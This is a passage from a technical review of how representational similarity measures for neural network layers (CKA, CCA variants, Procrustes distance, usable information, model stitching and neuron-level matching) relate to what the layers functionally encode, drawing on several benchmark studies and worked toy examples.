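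The HANS result complicates the informal check of specificity. HANS contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but one does not follow from the other. Ding and colleagues used 100 copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned from different random starts. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. All three measures detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences alone, so sensitivity to the random start is not always a fault. In layer 7 the three correlations were nearly equal, at about 0.65. In layer 12 they were 0.19 for CKA, 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.57 for PWCCA.

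The main text favours PWCCA over the unweighted CCA averages because it performed "far better", but the appendix supports this mainly for deletion, where PWCCA averages 0.87 and mean CCA averages 0.75. On HANS, mean CCA scores slightly higher.

The overall margins are small too. Across the six language rows, the averages are 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. Each row also reduces a layer's function to a single accuracy, so a measure's score depends on which skills the benchmark's designers chose to test. A probe for cats and trucks would score 100 per cent on $X$, $Z$ and $W$, so by that standard any distance between them is a false alarm. If the probe tested for the time of day instead, only the distance to $W$ would reflect a real difference.

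### What later benchmarks found

Klabunde and colleagues included a similar test in *ReSi*. They trained ten networks that differed only in random start, measured the similarity of the last hidden layers for all 45 pairs, and correlated it with two functional differences: the gap in accuracy, and the difference in the probabilities that the two networks assigned to the possible answers for each input. Positive values in the table mean that pairs with less similar layers tended to have larger functional differences.

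| Measure | Accuracy: GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 | Outputs: GraphSAGE | BERT | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Most of these correlations are far below the highest ones from 2021. Those came from sets in which depth varied or directions were missing, so the layers differed greatly by design. When only the random start varies, similarity is a weak predictor of which networks will be equally accurate. It better predicts which will give the same outputs, which makes sense because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. Procrustes distance has no clear advantage over CKA here.

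The negative PWCCA values for BERT may be due to the sample size. This test also used SST2. With 872 sentences and 768 independent neurons per layer, at least 665 of the canonical correlations between any two layers must equal 1.

Klabunde and colleagues also trained networks on data with artificial shortcuts, features that revealed the correct label with varying reliability. On GraphSAGE and ResNet18, Procrustes and CKA perfectly separated the groups of networks that relied on the shortcut to different degrees. On BERT, no measure did well. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, likewise calls the performance of similarity measures very task-dependent.

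*Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead tested which measures best separate families of models, and found that stricter alignments did better than looser ones. This test assumes that models from the same family should be more alike than models from different families, which the paper acknowledges is a human intuition. These later results don't overturn the 2021 experiments, but they suggest that the ranking of measures is specific to the layers and skills that Ding and colleagues tested.

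### What linear decoders read from two layers

A probe tests one task at a time. In 2024, Harvey and colleagues averaged over many tasks, which let them derive what a similarity score implies about decodable information.

A task is a target vector $z$ with one number for each of the $m$ inputs. The decoder reads $Xw$ from the layer, choosing weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac1m z^\top Xw-\frac12\,w^\top G(X)\,w,\qquad G(X)=\mu\,\frac{X^\top X}{m}+\nu I.$$

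The first term rewards agreement with the target. The second penalises large outputs in proportion to $\mu$ and large weights in proportion to $\nu$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best readout:

$$Xw^*=H_Xz,\qquad H_X=\frac1m\,X\,G(X)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Now draw $z$ at random, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1. The average squared difference between the readouts of two layers is then

$$\mathbb E\,\|H_Xz-H_Yz\|^2=\|H_X-H_Y\|_F^2.$$

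The average inner product of the two readouts, suitably normalised, equals linear CKA if the decoder is penalised only for large weights, and mean squared CCA if it is penalised only for large outputs and the layers have equal width. CKA and CCA can therefore differ because they correspond to different penalties on the decoder. A decoder needs large weights to use a layer's weak directions, so a penalty on weights discourages it from using them.

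With $\mu=0$ and $\nu=10$, the weight penalty equals the total variance of each layer in the example. When the target is the time of day, the decoder recovers $0.1b$ from $X$ and nothing from $W$. It hardly uses the weak neuron in $X$, so losing that neuron makes little difference. The average squared difference is 0.02 between $X$ and $W$ and 1.28 between $X$ and $Z$. With $\mu=1$ and $\nu=0$, the decoder recovers $b$ in full from $X$ and $Z$ and nothing from $W$, and the average squared differences from $X$ become 2 for $W$ and 0 for $Z$. Ridge regression, with $\mu=1$ and a positive $\nu$, lies between these two cases. The ranking of $W$ and $Z$ reverses at $\nu=9/7$, which is the canonical ridge threshold of about 5.1 divided by the number of inputs, four.

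Procrustes distance has a looser connection to decoding. Let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between the two layers after multiplying each by $G^{-1/2}/\sqrt m$, and suppose that $H_X$ and $H_Y$ both have trace 1. With the weight penalty above, $P$ is simply the normalised Procrustes distance. Using the equivalence with the Bures distance and inequalities from quantum information theory, Harvey and colleagues bound the difference $\Delta=H_X-H_Y$:

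$$P^2\le\|\Delta\|_*\le\sqrt{4P^2-P^4}.$$

The average decoding difference depends on the Frobenius norm of $\Delta$ instead. The ratio $R=\|\Delta\|_*^2/\|\Delta\|_F^2$ measures how many directions the difference is spread over, and dividing the squared bounds by it gives

$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\|H_Xz-H_Yz\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}.$$

Since $R$ is at least 2 for two different layers, the decoding difference must be small when $P$ is small. For $X$ and $Z$, $P^2=0.8$ and $R=2$, so the difference must lie between 0.32 and 1.28, and it is at the upper limit. For $X$ and $W$, $P^2=0.2$ and $R=2$, so the difference must lie between 0.02 and 0.38, and it is at the lower limit.

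If $R$ is large, the decoding difference can be small even when $P$ is not. Suppose two layers share one direction that holds half of each layer's variance, while the other half is spread evenly over 100 directions that they do not share. The Procrustes angle is 60 degrees. But the decoder relies almost entirely on the shared direction, so the average squared difference between readouts is only 0.005, compared with an average squared length of about 0.25 for each readout.

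How much we can infer about function from this depends on the assumptions. The decoders are penalised linear regressions, not classifiers. The targets are uncorrelated, so two nearly identical photographs get unrelated values, whereas most real tasks would give them the same label. Harvey and colleagues have a more general formula for correlated targets, but the link to CKA and CCA assumes uncorrelated ones. Averaging over tasks can also hide the loss of a single task, as it does with the time of day in $W$.

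### Usable information

The information a decoder can extract from a layer depends on the type of decoder. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, include this dependence in their definition of similarity. They choose a family of predictors, such as all linear ones. A layer's usable information about an answer is the amount by which access to the layer reduces the lowest prediction loss that the family can achieve. If the layer encodes the answer only nonlinearly, it may contain no usable information for a linear predictor.

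Two layers are functionally similar for a task if, given either one, the other adds no usable information about the answer. They are representationally similar if the same holds when the task is to recover the input. The answer to any deterministic task is a function of the input, so representationally similar layers are also functionally similar for every such task, provided that the family of predictors is closed under composition. Functional similarity for one task does not imply representational similarity. For example, $X$ and $W$ are functionally similar for telling cats from trucks, but they differ in what else they encode.

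In practice, Almudévar and Ortega score representational similarity by how much of each layer's variance a permitted map can predict from the other, and keep the lower of the two results. The scores with $X$ depend on the permitted maps:

| Permitted maps | $X$ and $Z$ | $X$ and $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Orthogonal with isotropic scaling | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Affine | 1.00 | 0.90 |

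Allowing more maps can never lower a score, but it can change which layer is the better match.

Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 58 image networks and 12,459 pairs of layers. They counted two layers as functionally similar if one network kept more than 95 per cent of its accuracy when it received the other's activations through a trained connector. The probability of functional similarity approached 1 as the representational score approached 1. Many pairs with low representational scores were also functionally similar, as the theory predicts. In a test on CIFAR-100, they scored the same layers on 100 fine classes and on the 20 broader groups that contain them. Functional similarity was higher on the broader task, with rare exceptions.

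The results also suggest that standard measures estimate how much information particular families of predictors can use. In fully connected networks, the score for orthogonal maps with scaling accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 65 per cent of the variation in SVCCA. CKA is therefore a good proxy for that score in this collection of networks, but the correlation doesn't prove that CKA estimates the same quantity. The experiments covered only image classifiers, compared layers only within the same type of network, and included no Transformers.

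The guarantee also requires a perfect score. $W$ scores 0.90 with $X$ under affine maps but fails completely on any task that needs the time of day.

### Swapping one layer for another

Model stitching directly tests whether layers are interchangeable by joining the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, as Godfrey and colleagues did. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only a small connector between them. The score is the combined network's accuracy relative to the receiving network's own. The connector is usually affine, so it can stretch activations as well as rotate them, and two layers can stitch perfectly even when the Procrustes distance between them is large. For example, an affine connector can turn $Z$ into $X$ exactly, although no rotation brings the two layers closer.

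Stitching also depends on direction. A layer's own computation is a perfect connector from its input to its output, but no connector can restore information that the layer discarded. Almudévar and Ortega found that many pairs stitched much better in one direction than the other, and they recommend testing both.

A successful stitch doesn't show that the connector has reproduced the activations the receiving network expects. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small residual networks could reach high accuracy even when the two stitched layers were far apart in depth, as long as the sending layer was the later one. They suspected that the connector was finding different activations that happened to produce the right answers.

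In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) stitched layers within a single network and tested whether each layer came out as most similar to itself. With connectors trained for accuracy, it did so 64 per cent of the time in ResNet-18 and 24 per cent in a small vision Transformer. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance passed every time, as they must, because a layer compared with itself gets the best possible score. Balogh and Jelasity attribute stitching's failures to activations unlike any that the receiving network normally produces.

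One alternative to training the connector on accuracy is to fit it by least squares, so that it reproduces the receiving layer's activations as closely as possible, and to use the remaining error as a distance. In ResNet-18, this distance identified the layer at the same depth in another network 93 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for connectors trained on accuracy and 96 per cent for CKA. All the methods did poorly on the vision Transformer, where CKA did best at 35 per cent. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that checking only the final output can hide differences in which inputs lead to the stitched activations.

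### The same readouts from different neurons

Two layers can match on every readout even when their individual neurons respond to different things. For example, each neuron of $X$ responds to either the object or the time of day, while both neurons in a copy of $X$ rotated by 45 degrees respond to a mixture of the two. CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance miss this difference because they ignore rotations. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, argue that this omission matters in trained networks.

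Researchers trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits and gave some of them an extra training loss that pulled neurons into groups, each specialising in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. To compare how the neurons were organised, they treated each neuron's responses as a point and used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the pattern of distances among neurons in one network with that in another. The table gives average similarities to the ordinary networks over 20 random starts.

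| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with grouped neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, share of variance explained | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Neither CKA nor Procrustes showed a significant difference. But the grouped networks relied on more digit-specific sets of neurons to reach their answers, and they were less accurate on heavily blurred images (28 per cent compared with 32). In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, Bertram and colleagues also found that well-chosen samples of at most 5 per cent of the neurons could bring most standard scores close to their maximum. These scores therefore leave the organisation of the other neurons largely untested.

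The experiment shows convincingly that neurons can be organised differently even when the scores match, but it is weaker evidence that the difference affects behaviour. The gap on blurred images was significant only when averaged over the strongest levels of blur, not at any single level. The extra loss also made neurons more selective and changed the connections between them, so the grouping itself may not have caused the gap. When the loss was five times as strong, the standard scores did fall (CKA to 0.94), but the neuron-based similarity fell much further, to 0.28.

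Bertram and colleagues present their measure as a complement to the standard ones, which were not designed to show that two networks share the same circuits. Permutation and soft matching distances also compare individual neurons and are simpler to compute, but the study did not include them, so it does not show whether they would have detected the grouping equally well.
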